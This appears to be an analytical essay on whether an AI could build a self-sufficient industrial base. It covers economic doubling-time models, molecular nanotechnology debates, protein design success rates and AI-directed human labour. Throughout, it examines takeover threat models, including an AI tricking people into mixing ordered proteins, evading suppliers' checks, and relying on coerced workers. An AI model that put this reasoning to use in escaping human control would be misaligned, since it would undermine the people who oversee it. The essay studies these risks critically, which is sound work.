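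| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

He expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns.

The cost of robots and computers has little effect on how fast the economy could double, because they are a small part of what it has to build. If both cost ten times as much, an economy that ran day and night would still double in 1.5 years, before counting the other costs. But if AI needed a hundred times Binder's estimate of computing power, which is within the plausible range, growth could be much slower.

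Mining metal is not a serious obstacle either. To double the world's stock of buildings and machines, miners would have to extract about as much copper as people have mined in all of history, and from poorer ore. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron is abundant. Oil is scarcer, and Binder estimates that building an economy four times the size of today's would largely exhaust it.

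Growth may then be slower than the table suggests. Its estimates double the amount of equipment needed for mining and drilling, partly to allow for a switch to cleaner power. When Binder models a complete switch to solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected in 2030, an economy running day and night takes 1.5 years to double, not counting construction delays. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage is not enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed. An AI that did not care about the climate could burn coal, which would last through several doublings of the economy.

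Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. Binder assumes an average of six months between using materials in a building and getting output from it, which corresponds to a construction time of about a year. TSMC took more than three years to build a chip factory in Arizona. Even if every building took four years, the economy would double in about 1.4 years, not counting the extra cost of mining and energy.

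Consumption slows growth the most, making the doubling time roughly twice as long. An AI that had outlived humans would have no households to supply, so the row above consumption is more relevant to it. Its economy would still grow more slowly if it used its factories for anything other than expansion, such as weapons or extra computing.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries. He set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data were unreliable, and found an average doubling time of 1.3 years for the others. So the result does not depend on anything specific to the United States. But he used nearly the same method for every country, so the check cannot reveal a mistake in the method.

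### Why the first doubling takes longest

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy has too many shops, homes and offices and too few machine makers. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery accounts for 17% of output, compared with about 1% today.

The two-industry example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the economy starts with $10 of machinery output a year and $20 of electricity, of which households use $18. It has $70 of machines, and $7 of them wear out each year, so only $3 of new machinery is left for expansion and the economy grows by about 4% a year. If it keeps households supplied and invests everything else, machinery output doubles in two and a half years. Electricity output barely changes at first, because machine makers use little of it, and takes 6.4 years to double. The second doubling takes two years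 and the third 1.6.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the growth of an automated economy across 71 industries. He keeps household consumption at today's level and has an imaginary planner choose the investments that maximise growth. Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them now. Energy is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Binder uses energy to measure the size of the economy because every other industry needs it.

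| Years for energy output to double | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-industry example | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Binder, plants run as they do now | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Binder, day and night | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The figures in the table leave out construction delays. With realistic delays, the first doubling takes about four years, even if plants run day and night. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

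These four years start when machines can do all the work at a reasonable cost. They do not include the time needed to develop such machines or any delay while investors hesitate.

### Growth from a seed

Binder also has a simpler model, in which investors build a fully automated industry beside the ordinary economy. Each year they put a share *s* of the ordinary economy's output *Y* into it, and the automated industry reinvests everything it makes. Its capital *K* then grows at

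d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*,

where *g* is the von Neumann growth rate. If *K* starts at zero and *Y* stays constant, the solution is

*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1).

Let *k* be the amount of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. Total output has doubled when the automated industry produces as much as the ordinary economy, which requires capital of *kY*. Setting *K* equal to *kY* and solving for the time gives

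*T* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)/*g*.

The United States spends about 13% of its output on buildings and equipment, which Binder treats as the most that investors could divert. With a growth rate of 0.6 a year, close to his figure with delays, and three dollars of capital for each dollar of output, *gk*/*s* is 1.8/0.13, or about 13.8. *T* is then ln(14.8)/0.6, or about 4.5 years. If investors diverted only 0.1% of output, *T* would be about 12.5 years. Binder's own figures for these two cases are about five years and about twelve.

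So cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years, because the automated industry soon grows mostly from its own output. A government that wanted to prevent an industrial explosion by discouraging investment would therefore have to stop nearly all of it. A lower growth rate matters more. At 0.3 a year, it would take about seven years with 13% invested and nearly 23 with 0.1%.

### How quickly could robots double?

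In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar doubling time with a much simpler calculation. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they could in principle build the same amount again in about two years. This ignores the cost of labour, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock work to make up for it. They think better management by AI could make production two to four times faster, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

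Davidson and Hadshar's other method starts from a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as long and twice as well would earn $240,000, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. But that price holds only if the factory already exists and will be used for years. Each doubling would need new factories, which would make each robot cost far more, and nobody can build a factory in a few weeks. After allowing for this and for cheaper labour, they again estimate that a doubling would take about a year, though they trust this method less.

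The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him and a colleague for suggesting the first method. They also call their note rough, and their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, though demand once doubled the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars about every two years.

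In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and ask how fast manufacturers could build factories and obtain parts. Binder reports that they find 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand surges. Another reader's summary gives a lower range of 1.5 to 3 million, or perhaps 10 million if everything goes right. All of these figures are far above the 510,000 that IDC expects for 2030, but IDC was forecasting sales, not how many robots factories could make if robots became much more useful.

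Binder's model has more than 20 million robots at work around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. He takes the Epoch study as a sign that his early numbers are not absurd. But the study supports only his robot numbers for the first few years. It does not show that the power stations and chip factories the robots depend on could grow as fast.

### Faster methods

Binder's calculation uses the production methods of 2017, which firms chose because workers were expensive and had to be present. In the third part of the series, he considers what automated firms could do differently. They would not need offices, car parks or cabs on their excavators. They could run every plant more like the best ones in their industry. They could also build cheaper machines that wore out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last thirty years would do nearly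 all its work after the economy had grown so large that the machine's output hardly mattered.

Older production methods could also speed up growth. Since 1947 American industry has replaced workers with machinery, so it needs more capital for each dollar of output, and its von Neumann growth rate has fallen by more than half. If cheap robots could do the workers' jobs, a steel mill designed for many workers and little machinery would again be the better choice. Binder's model allows methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that he could compare across those years.

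Binder concludes that a doubling time of four to eight months is possible with known methods. Some of the gains are better supported than others. An automated factory clearly doesn't need an office block, but a 1947 steel mill wouldn't help make a 2026 processor, and Binder got the limits on how cheaply each kind of machine could be built from the AI model Claude, without any measurements to support them.

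### Physical limits

New technology might speed up growth further, but an energy system cannot grow faster than its own output allows. If it takes *P* years to produce as much energy as was used to build it, its growth rate is at most 1/*P* a year. Binder calculates that an American power industry based on today's solar farms would take about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year.

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for decades. In the fourth part, Binder designs one to last a year. It is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick that robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. With iron-air batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After including the energy and time needed to build the factories, Binder estimates that energy production could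 double in 16 days at the fastest.

Nobody has built such a system. Its light-absorbing material is not yet used at large scale, and researchers have tested a catalyst for the batteries for only hundreds of hours, though it would need to last a year. The 16 days also reflect only the limit set by energy, and another industry might slow growth more. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably would not, but he is less sure about robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains.

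### What a dollar total can hide

The original calculation is also least convincing for chips. In the tables, a dollar of one machine counts the same as a dollar of any other from the same industry. If the economy needs twice as many EUV scanners, the calculation assumes that the machinery industry doubles its output, but ASML and ZEISS would have to expand first.

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that production of the most advanced chips could well be the main bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chipmaking is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long delivery times by building more capacity. But he acknowledged that he hadn't investigated in detail and could be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

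An input can account for a small share of spending and still be hard to expand. Suppose the economy doubles every year but the number of scanners doubles only every three years. After five years, the economy is 32 times as large but has only about three times as many scanners. Relative to the size of the economy, the number of scanners has fallen to about a tenth of what it was, however little they cost. If nothing could replace them, the economy's growth would have to slow to the rate at which the number of scanners grows.

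The economy could probably replace some of them. Another commenter suggested that factories might expand the supply of simpler chips quickly even if EUV was hard to scale. Simpler chips are less efficient, so the model's figure for computing would have to rise, but computers are a small enough part of the total that a tenfold rise would be manageable. However, simpler chips would remove only the need for EUV scanners, and the model does not show how fast the supply of resist, pure quartz or skilled repair could grow.

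The tables obscure imports in the same way. A scanner that an American fab buys from the Netherlands appears as a purchase of machinery, so Binder's closed economy produces it with the methods of American machinery makers. This matters a great deal for a country or an AI that has lost access to the scanners, though it may not matter much for the world as a whole, where somebody does make them. China has a larger manufacturing industry than the United States and has spent years trying to make these scanners itself.

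### Weak links

Even a task that costs very little can hold back everything that depends on it. In a 2017 paper on AI and growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend more on tasks that are essential but hard to improve than on what an economy does well. Such tasks are often called weak links. Farming shows how they can limit the gains from automation. Machines now let a few farmers feed a whole country, but food has become such a small part of the economy that further gains in farming add little to overall growth.

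Benjamin Jones took the idea of explosive growth seriously. His *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's 2021 report, calls the report thought-provoking and balanced.

Binder can set aside many weak links because he measures physical output instead of gross domestic product (GDP). If people insisted on human babysitters and singers, those services would become expensive and take up a growing share of GDP, but steel mills would still produce the steel for more steel mills. Physical output is the better measure of whether an AI could maintain and expand its own industry.

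The argument is harder to answer when the weak link is inside a factory. Binder again replies that workers freed by automation could do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 remained, output could grow twentyfold, which is also the limit Amdahl's law gives. So Binder accepts a ceiling but thinks it is high. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings. If the first takes four years and the others take one to two years each, people would have seven to eleven years to automate the last tasks. Binder thinks they probably would, which is a reasonable guess but not a result of the model.

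The reply also assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks. A former driver could soon learn to plug in awkward connectors, perhaps with an AI giving directions. Polishing mirrors for EUV scanners would take much longer to learn, and the tasks that are hard to automate are likely to include many like it. Some delays don't depend on labour, such as the months a wafer spends in a fab.

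Binder thinks economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and he grants that they may be right. His tables assume full automation, so they cannot show whether it will happen. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, similarly objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood".

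### An economy, not an agent

All of these growth rates describe a whole economy with hundreds of industries, not one AI with a workshop. The equation has no minimum size, so it gives the same doubling time for an economy a millionth as large, even though nobody can build a millionth of an EUV scanner or run a millionth of a smelter.

If an isolated AI started with $1 billion of factories, less than the price of a single advanced fab, and expanded them at a rate of 0.6 a year, it could match American output in about 19 years (ln 90,000 / 0.6). That output is about $30 trillion a year, which would take $90 trillion of capital at three dollars of capital per dollar of output. But the growth rate applies only if the original $1 billion includes a working version of every industry the others need. If the AI had to import 4% of its equipment, as in NASA's figures for a space factory with 96% closure,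 it would need about $3.6 trillion of parts from someone else. Binder's automated industry avoids this problem because the ordinary economy next to it supplies whatever it cannot yet make.

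## Could molecular machines or engineered cells replace the industrial base?

A bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains all the machinery it needs to make another bacterium from simple chemicals. Nobody can build an EUV scanner, the machine that prints advanced chips, at anything like that scale. If an AI could design something as compact as a bacterium that built things to order, it might not need smelters, chip factories or suppliers.

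In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined how an AI that could act only over the internet might build molecular nanotechnology. The AI first works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs. It orders them from companies that make biological molecules for researchers, then pays or tricks somebody to get them mixed. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can take instructions from outside. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and repeats the process until it has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take a week, which would feel like more than 19,000 years to an AI that thought a million times faster than people. He offered the story as an illustration and thought that a cleverer mind might find a better plan.

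The story assumes several separate things:

1. The AI can design many proteins that work together, which is harder than predicting the shape of one.
2. Suppliers make what it orders and do not refuse.
3. Somebody does the laboratory work correctly.
4. The parts assemble into a working machine, at the first attempt or soon after.
5. That machine can build others out of something stronger than protein.
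6. The later machines can find materials and energy, copy themselves, and make what the AI needs, including computers.
7. Nobody stops the project while it still depends on suppliers.

If each of these had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21%. That figure is too low, because an AI could repeat a failed step or find a way around it. Yudkowsky compares the task to breaking into a computer by combining several small weaknesses, and expects the AI to switch paths whenever one is blocked. Switching paths works well when the obstacle is a person or firm, since an AI that one supplier turned away could try another. It works less well for chemistry, because trying again would not help if protein machines cannot build in stronger materials.

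### Drexler's machines

The engineer Eric Drexler originated the idea of molecular manufacturing and made the technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed using tiny mechanical arms to hold each reactive molecule and press it against the exact spot where it should bond, a method called mechanosynthesis. The arms would work in a vacuum so that stray molecules could not react with the held molecule first.

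At room temperature, however, everything on this scale shakes. If an arm has stiffness *k*, its tip typically strays from its intended position by

*σ* = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*),

where *T* is the temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tip strays by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms. An arm a hundred times softer strays by 0.2 nanometres, enough to hit the wrong atom. Drexler therefore wanted to build his machines from diamond or similarly stiff materials, which he called diamondoid.

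Small machines can also work fast, because their parts travel such short distances. In an earlier book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a machine of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second, so it could copy itself in about 17 minutes. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who took up the idea in the early 2000s, describes a factory that might fit on a desk. It would run on electricity and take in natural gas, propane or acetylene, plus small amounts of a few other simple molecules. An AI with such a factory would hardly need a supply chain. But according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, there is little consensus about whether anyone could build one, or how.

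### Fingers and enzymes

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that nobody could build a machine that assembles things atom by atom. In 2001 he argued that such a machine would have to control all the atoms around the place where a bond forms, and that the fingers it needed would be too fat to fit there. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

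Smalley and Drexler argued about molecular machines in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler said his designs did not need fingers to grip every atom, since enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, already assemble molecules without them. Smalley replied that to control a reaction Drexler would need "something very much like an enzyme", and that enzymes work in water. He argued that a machine based on them could make the kinds of material living things make, but not steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said he had mentioned enzymes only to show that positioning molecules works, and that his factories would be dry.

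Smalley was wrong to suggest that only enzymes can control chemistry, since manufacturers already grow diamond films from hot gas without enzymes. But the manufacturers don't choose where each atom goes. Drexler had calculations for his proposed method but could not point to a machine that built anything with it.

Laboratories had begun positioning individual atoms before the debate, and they have made some progress since. In 1990 IBM researchers spelled "IBM" by dragging xenon atoms across a very cold surface with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. In 1999 researchers at Cornell University used a microscope tip to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. By 2003 another group could move chosen silicon atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone. In 2012 researchers in Australia made a transistor whose working part was a single phosphorus atom, positioned with the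 help of a scanning tunnelling microscope.

All of this took place on flat surfaces. In 2023 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who does such experiments, said that nobody had yet used these microscopes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. The microscopes are also slow. At one atom a second, building Drexler's machine of a billion atoms would take 32 years.

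Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distinguishes this "hard" path from a "soft" one that starts with biological molecules. Drexler thinks the soft path is more promising, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard one.

### Ten months on diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, tried to build molecular machines from diamond. The physicist titotal describes the effort in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), whose title comes from Yudkowsky's phrase for microscopic machines that would copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. Freitas had previously worked on NASA's lunar factory. The collaboration hoped to be assembling complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030.

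One paper describes simulations of a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Friction hardly exists at this scale, so the tool cannot simply grip the pair. It has to bond to the carbon, press it onto the surface until it bonds there too, and then pull away. But pulling the carbon back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. The tool left the carbon in place in one simulation out of five with germanium atoms at its tip, and in none with silicon atoms. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe. The first paper also found that two of these tools would fuse if they met, and that a tool would become useless if it picked up hydrogen from a neighbour.

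Only Moriarty's group attempted the experiments. After ten months it had a few poor images of the diamond surface, and without good images nobody could tell whether an atom had gone where it should. A damaged microscope tip was one reason for the delay. On silicon, researchers can often repair the tip by pushing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The group changed to silicon and made a tiny switch that a tip could flip.

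Theorists spent years designing tools for a surface that experimenters could barely see. An AI working only from their calculations might have chosen the same surface. titotal guesses that, at the present rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanofactory is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all. Earlier forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

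Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied that the relevant question is whether a million superintelligent AIs could succeed within a few years, not how fast research is moving now. He guesses the chance is about 50% for some kind of very powerful nanofactory, though he admits he made that figure up, and only 5% for one made of diamondoid, because a material that was merely good enough would take much less research. titotal gives diamondoid factories at most a 10% chance of being possible even in principle, but is over 95% sure that something more impressive than bacteria and viruses could copy itself.

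Kokotajlo and titotal disagree more about speed than about physics. In titotal's view, an AI would have to choose between laboratories with human staff, which work at a human pace, and automated laboratories, which people would first need years to build. Kokotajlo thinks that an AI with control of an obedient country could have people do the physical work and might build an automated laboratory in less than a year. He may be right, but that AI would still be using human industry.

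Yudkowsky broadly endorsed Kokotajlo's reply and now speaks of "covalently bonded" bacteria instead, meaning ones held together by the strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* thought that people who have to replace their favourite mechanism should become a little less confident in their conclusion. Another answered that the mechanism was only ever an example. The first argument is stronger, because people presumably choose the examples they think most likely to work. Another reader reported that at least two private companies were still pursuing mechanosynthesis.

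### Cells already copy themselves

The proposal is much harder to dismiss when it starts with living cells. An alga needs sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and a few minerals to make a complete copy of itself, without any factory. In the terms of NASA's study, it has full closure in matter, energy and information. In a discussion of *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky describes algae as solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and suggests that an AI could repurpose them to build its computers. He agrees with Cotra that an AI would need something like this before it could do without the people who keep it running.

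Cells also multiply far faster than factories. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* notes that 20 generations turn one microscopic self-copying machine into more than a million. If a cell weighing a trillionth of a gram and its descendants divided once a day, they would weigh about a million tonnes after 80 days. Organisms more complex than bacteria can also multiply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar point out that, in good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Living things also repair themselves, and Lee noted that ordinary manufacturing cannot imitate this.

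In practice, growth stops when cells run out of something they need. The blogger bhauth notes in *grey goo is unlikely* that algae and bacteria often run short of iron. A larger gap in the argument is that cells prove only that a compact system can copy itself, not that such a system could also make whatever an AI wanted.

Yudkowsky expects that intelligent design could greatly improve on biology's molecular machines. Proteins keep their shape mainly through weak forces, which he likens to static cling, and a material breaks at its weakest link. Evolution also proceeds by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself. It has seldom produced a freely turning wheel because the wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, whereas an engineer can design both at once.

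His comparison with diamond is weaker than it sounds. Other participants pointed out that diamond resists steady pressure better than bone but can shatter under a sudden blow. A physicist among them thought the best composite of diamond and graphene would be both hard and tough, and would outperform bone, tooth or spider silk by less than a factor of ten.

*grey goo is unlikely* makes a more basic objection. An enzyme has to change shape to grab one molecule and release another, so some of its bonds must be weak. A fully rigid machine might be unable to release the molecule it holds, and the simulated diamond tool had the same problem. The ingredients for building diamond at ordinary temperatures would destroy any enzyme, and the work needs a vacuum that a machine the size of a cell could not maintain. In bhauth's view, a rigid arm inside a cell would add nothing, because it would still need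 the rest of the cell to feed and power it.

One critic asked how this applies to the simulated tools, which do not resemble enzymes. Another said that bhauth takes the problems one at a time and ignores designs that change several things at once. That is a fair criticism of any claim that nothing better than a cell can exist. bhauth has designed a way of capturing carbon dioxide that is said to be more efficient than the natural ones, so evolution has left at least some room for improvement. But the essay does show that nobody should assume stronger bonds are enough to make a stronger bacterium.

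### What cells cannot make

An AI needs computers, which cells are bad at making. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at up to about 100 metres a second. A processor runs through billions of cycles a second, and its signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. No organism makes a pure silicon crystal or lays down copper wiring. Metals are especially hard to build with, because a machine that added aluminium atom by atom in water or air would produce aluminium oxide.

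The human brain shows that cells can compute, and it uses only about 20 watts. But to move into living tissue, an AI that runs on chips would need its software translated, and nobody knows how to do that. It would also have to grow the tissue, keep it alive and get data in and out.

One of bhauth's critics suggests using biology for growth and dry machinery for valuable products such as processors. There are early signs that combining them could help with chipmaking. In 2020, researchers reported using folded DNA to line up carbon nanotubes for transistors, as little as about ten nanometres apart, though they still needed ordinary chipmaking equipment for other parts of the device.

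Cells could more easily replace other parts of industry. They already produce timber, fuels, plastics and drugs, and trees need less maintenance than a steel mill. An AI with a large stock of salvaged processors, like the one Byrnes imagined, could use engineered organisms for bulk materials while it learned to make chips. It would still need electricity, and crops typically store only about 1% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them, while a solar panel converts about 20% into electricity.

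### How often do designs work?

AlphaFold can predict the shapes of natural proteins, so there is less reason than in 2008 to doubt that an AI could master proteins. Designing a new protein that does a particular job is harder, but success rates have risen quickly. Most of the evidence concerns binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target.

Before 2023, researchers often had to test tens of thousands of designs for each target, and fewer than 1% worked. In 2023 the University of Washington group that built RFdiffusion, an AI design tool, reported that 19% of its designs bound their targets. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported success rates of 9% to 88% for its AlphaProteo system on seven targets, and no success on an eighth. In 2025 the group that built BindCraft reported success rates of 10% to 100%, averaging about 46%.

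These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the groups chose different targets and counted success differently. Still, a laboratory that once needed thousands of attempts can now often succeed with a few dozen. But sticking to a target is one of the simplest things a protein can do, whereas an enzyme has to guide a reaction through several stages. In 2025, researchers designed enzymes that carried out a multi-step reaction, but the best were far less efficient than the best natural enzymes.

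The largest designs that have worked are whole genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI models trained on DNA to write new versions of a small, well-studied phage. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some reproduced faster than the natural phage.

This was a striking result because all the genes in a genome have to work together. But the phage has only 11 genes, and the models were generating variations on a known virus. A phage also relies on its host to make proteins and supply energy. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with 473 genes, the fewest of any free-living cell then known. The team did not know what 149 of those genes did. Designing a cell that builds computers would mean adding new functions to a system that biologists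 did not fully understand even in its simplest form.

### A smaller laboratory

These success rates indicate how difficult the mail-order scenario would be. Suppose a machine has *n* different parts and each design works with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the AI submits one design per part, the chance that all of them work is *pⁿ*.

| Success rate per part | 10 parts all work | 50 parts all work |
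|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0.04% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A bacterial ribosome, the natural machine that Yudkowsky's first-generation device most resembles, has more than 50 proteins and several strands of RNA. To build something that complex in one attempt, the AI would need to get nearly every part right. The parts would also have to fit together, which the formula leaves out. Perhaps a superintelligent AI could reach 99.9% accuracy, but nobody has shown that the existing data contain enough information for that.

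Testing makes the task much easier. If only 5% of designs work, an AI that tests 60 versions of a part has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). It can test many parts at the same time, keep the ones that work, and then try those in combination. The time this takes depends more on the number of rounds than on the number of designs. If each round of ordering, delivery and testing takes two weeks, 20 rounds take 40 weeks. By comparison, ten rounds in a chip fab could take five years.

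Biological experiments use small samples and cheap ingredients, and many bacteria divide in less than an hour. The work fits on a bench instead of in a $27 billion building, and outsiders would find it harder to notice. But the AI would still have to run the experiments. Yudkowsky's one-week timetable leaves time for a great deal of thinking but perhaps only one round of results, so it works only if almost nothing needs a second attempt.

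The small laboratory also depends heavily on the wider economy. Other firms make its enzymes, purified chemicals, plastic tubes and instruments, and couriers deliver them. An AI could use these services as long as people provided them. Suppliers can also interfere, since many already check orders for dangerous sequences and could check their customers more thoroughly.

In the later stages, the AI would have no archive like the one AlphaFold learned from. Nobody has yet made a machine that builds in diamond or an alga that grows processors, so somebody would have to make the first examples and examine them. Moriarty's group needed a better microscope tip to get a clear picture of a diamond surface, which it would not have learned from cheap protein tests.

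## Could an AI rely on people instead, and would that restrain it?

An AI that needed a microscope tip repaired or a dish of cells looked after could pay a person, who might already have the skill, instead of first building a robot to do it. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could use human computers, machines and laboratories to build its own infrastructure until it became self-sufficient. New companies similarly start by relying on existing suppliers rather than producing their own raw materials. But the argument assumes that people would keep supplying the AI and that the AI could get useful work out of them.

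AI systems have begun to manage people on a very small scale. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

### AI-directed labour

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, before robots can replace the workers. Workers would carry cameras and microphones, perhaps just a phone, so the AI could watch each of them work and tell them how to do it better. It would also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and it would coordinate people on large projects, changing the plan as work went on. This doesn't require better robots, so it could start as soon as AI was clever enough, though workers and regulators might slow it down.

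They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2× | People leave desk jobs for physical work |
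| Total | About 10× | The product is 12, which they round down |

The first two gains probably overlap, since some firms are more productive partly because they have better workers. Top firms may also have better machines, which an AI cannot provide by giving advice. Twice as many workers will produce twice as much only if they have enough equipment, and a fab that doubled its technicians would still have the same number of lithography scanners. A tenfold increase therefore looks more like an upper limit for the first few years than a forecast, and Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain about the size of the gains. The extra output would also belong to the firms that produced it, so an AI would have to buy or take whatever it wanted to use.

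### A trial with novices

The estimate assumes that workers do better with an AI advising them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs) as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them, and nobody to ask.

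The tasks were modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a modified virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.6, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

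Too few people finished for the trial to settle much. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. So the result neither supports nor refutes a twofold gain for each worker.

The participants' difficulties are more informative. Growing cells takes skills that people usually learn from a colleague, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Even without AI, many more novices managed it than the researchers had expected. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to see how something was done. For the DNA task, participants using AI needed it to analyse sequences and choose the right materials, and it often got these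 wrong. These were mistakes in explicit knowledge, where an AI ought to be strong, and newer models may make fewer of them. The best models in the trial are now more than a year old, and one of them, GPT-5, was available only for the last two weeks.

The trial also differed from the scenario Davidson and Hadshar describe. The novices decided when to consult the AI and what to ask it, and they often could not tell when an answer was wrong. Two fifths of the AI group never showed the AI a picture of their work. An AI watching through a camera could interrupt someone about to spoil a sample. An AI with money would also hire a technician who had been growing cells for years. But the participants did not have to obtain their materials or set up the laboratory, so novices starting from nothing would probably have done worse.

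### How many people would it need?

If AI-directed workers became much more productive, an AI would need fewer of them. Nobody has counted how many people today's AI systems depend on, but Cotra guesses tens of millions. Lee gives the same figure for a future society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and directs people through earpieces.

If the number of people needed fell to thousands, as Cotra thinks it could, machines would do nearly all the physical work. The few remaining people would do odd jobs, like the workers in a highly automated factory who move things from one place to another. Lee's counterexamples include his miner in Chile, loggers, people who climb telephone poles to replace cables, and people who squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. He could not say whether the number needed would be millions or hundreds of millions.

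Suppose the work takes 30 million people today. If machines took over 99% of it and nothing else changed, 300,000 people would still be needed. To get down to 3,000, machines would have to do 99.99% of it. Distance makes this harder, because someone who spends an hour a week clearing a jammed conveyor in Chile cannot spend the rest of the week working in Taiwan. If the AI could tolerate longer stoppages, it could fly repair crews between sites, or close the awkward sites and buy from fewer mines.

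An AI that relied on thirty million workers, about one in 270 of the world's population, would need the cooperation of whole countries, including the farms, schools and hospitals that support those workers. If it needed only three thousand, about one in 2.7 million, it might find enough defectors or coerced workers, as Cotra warns, and it could feed them from a stockpile.

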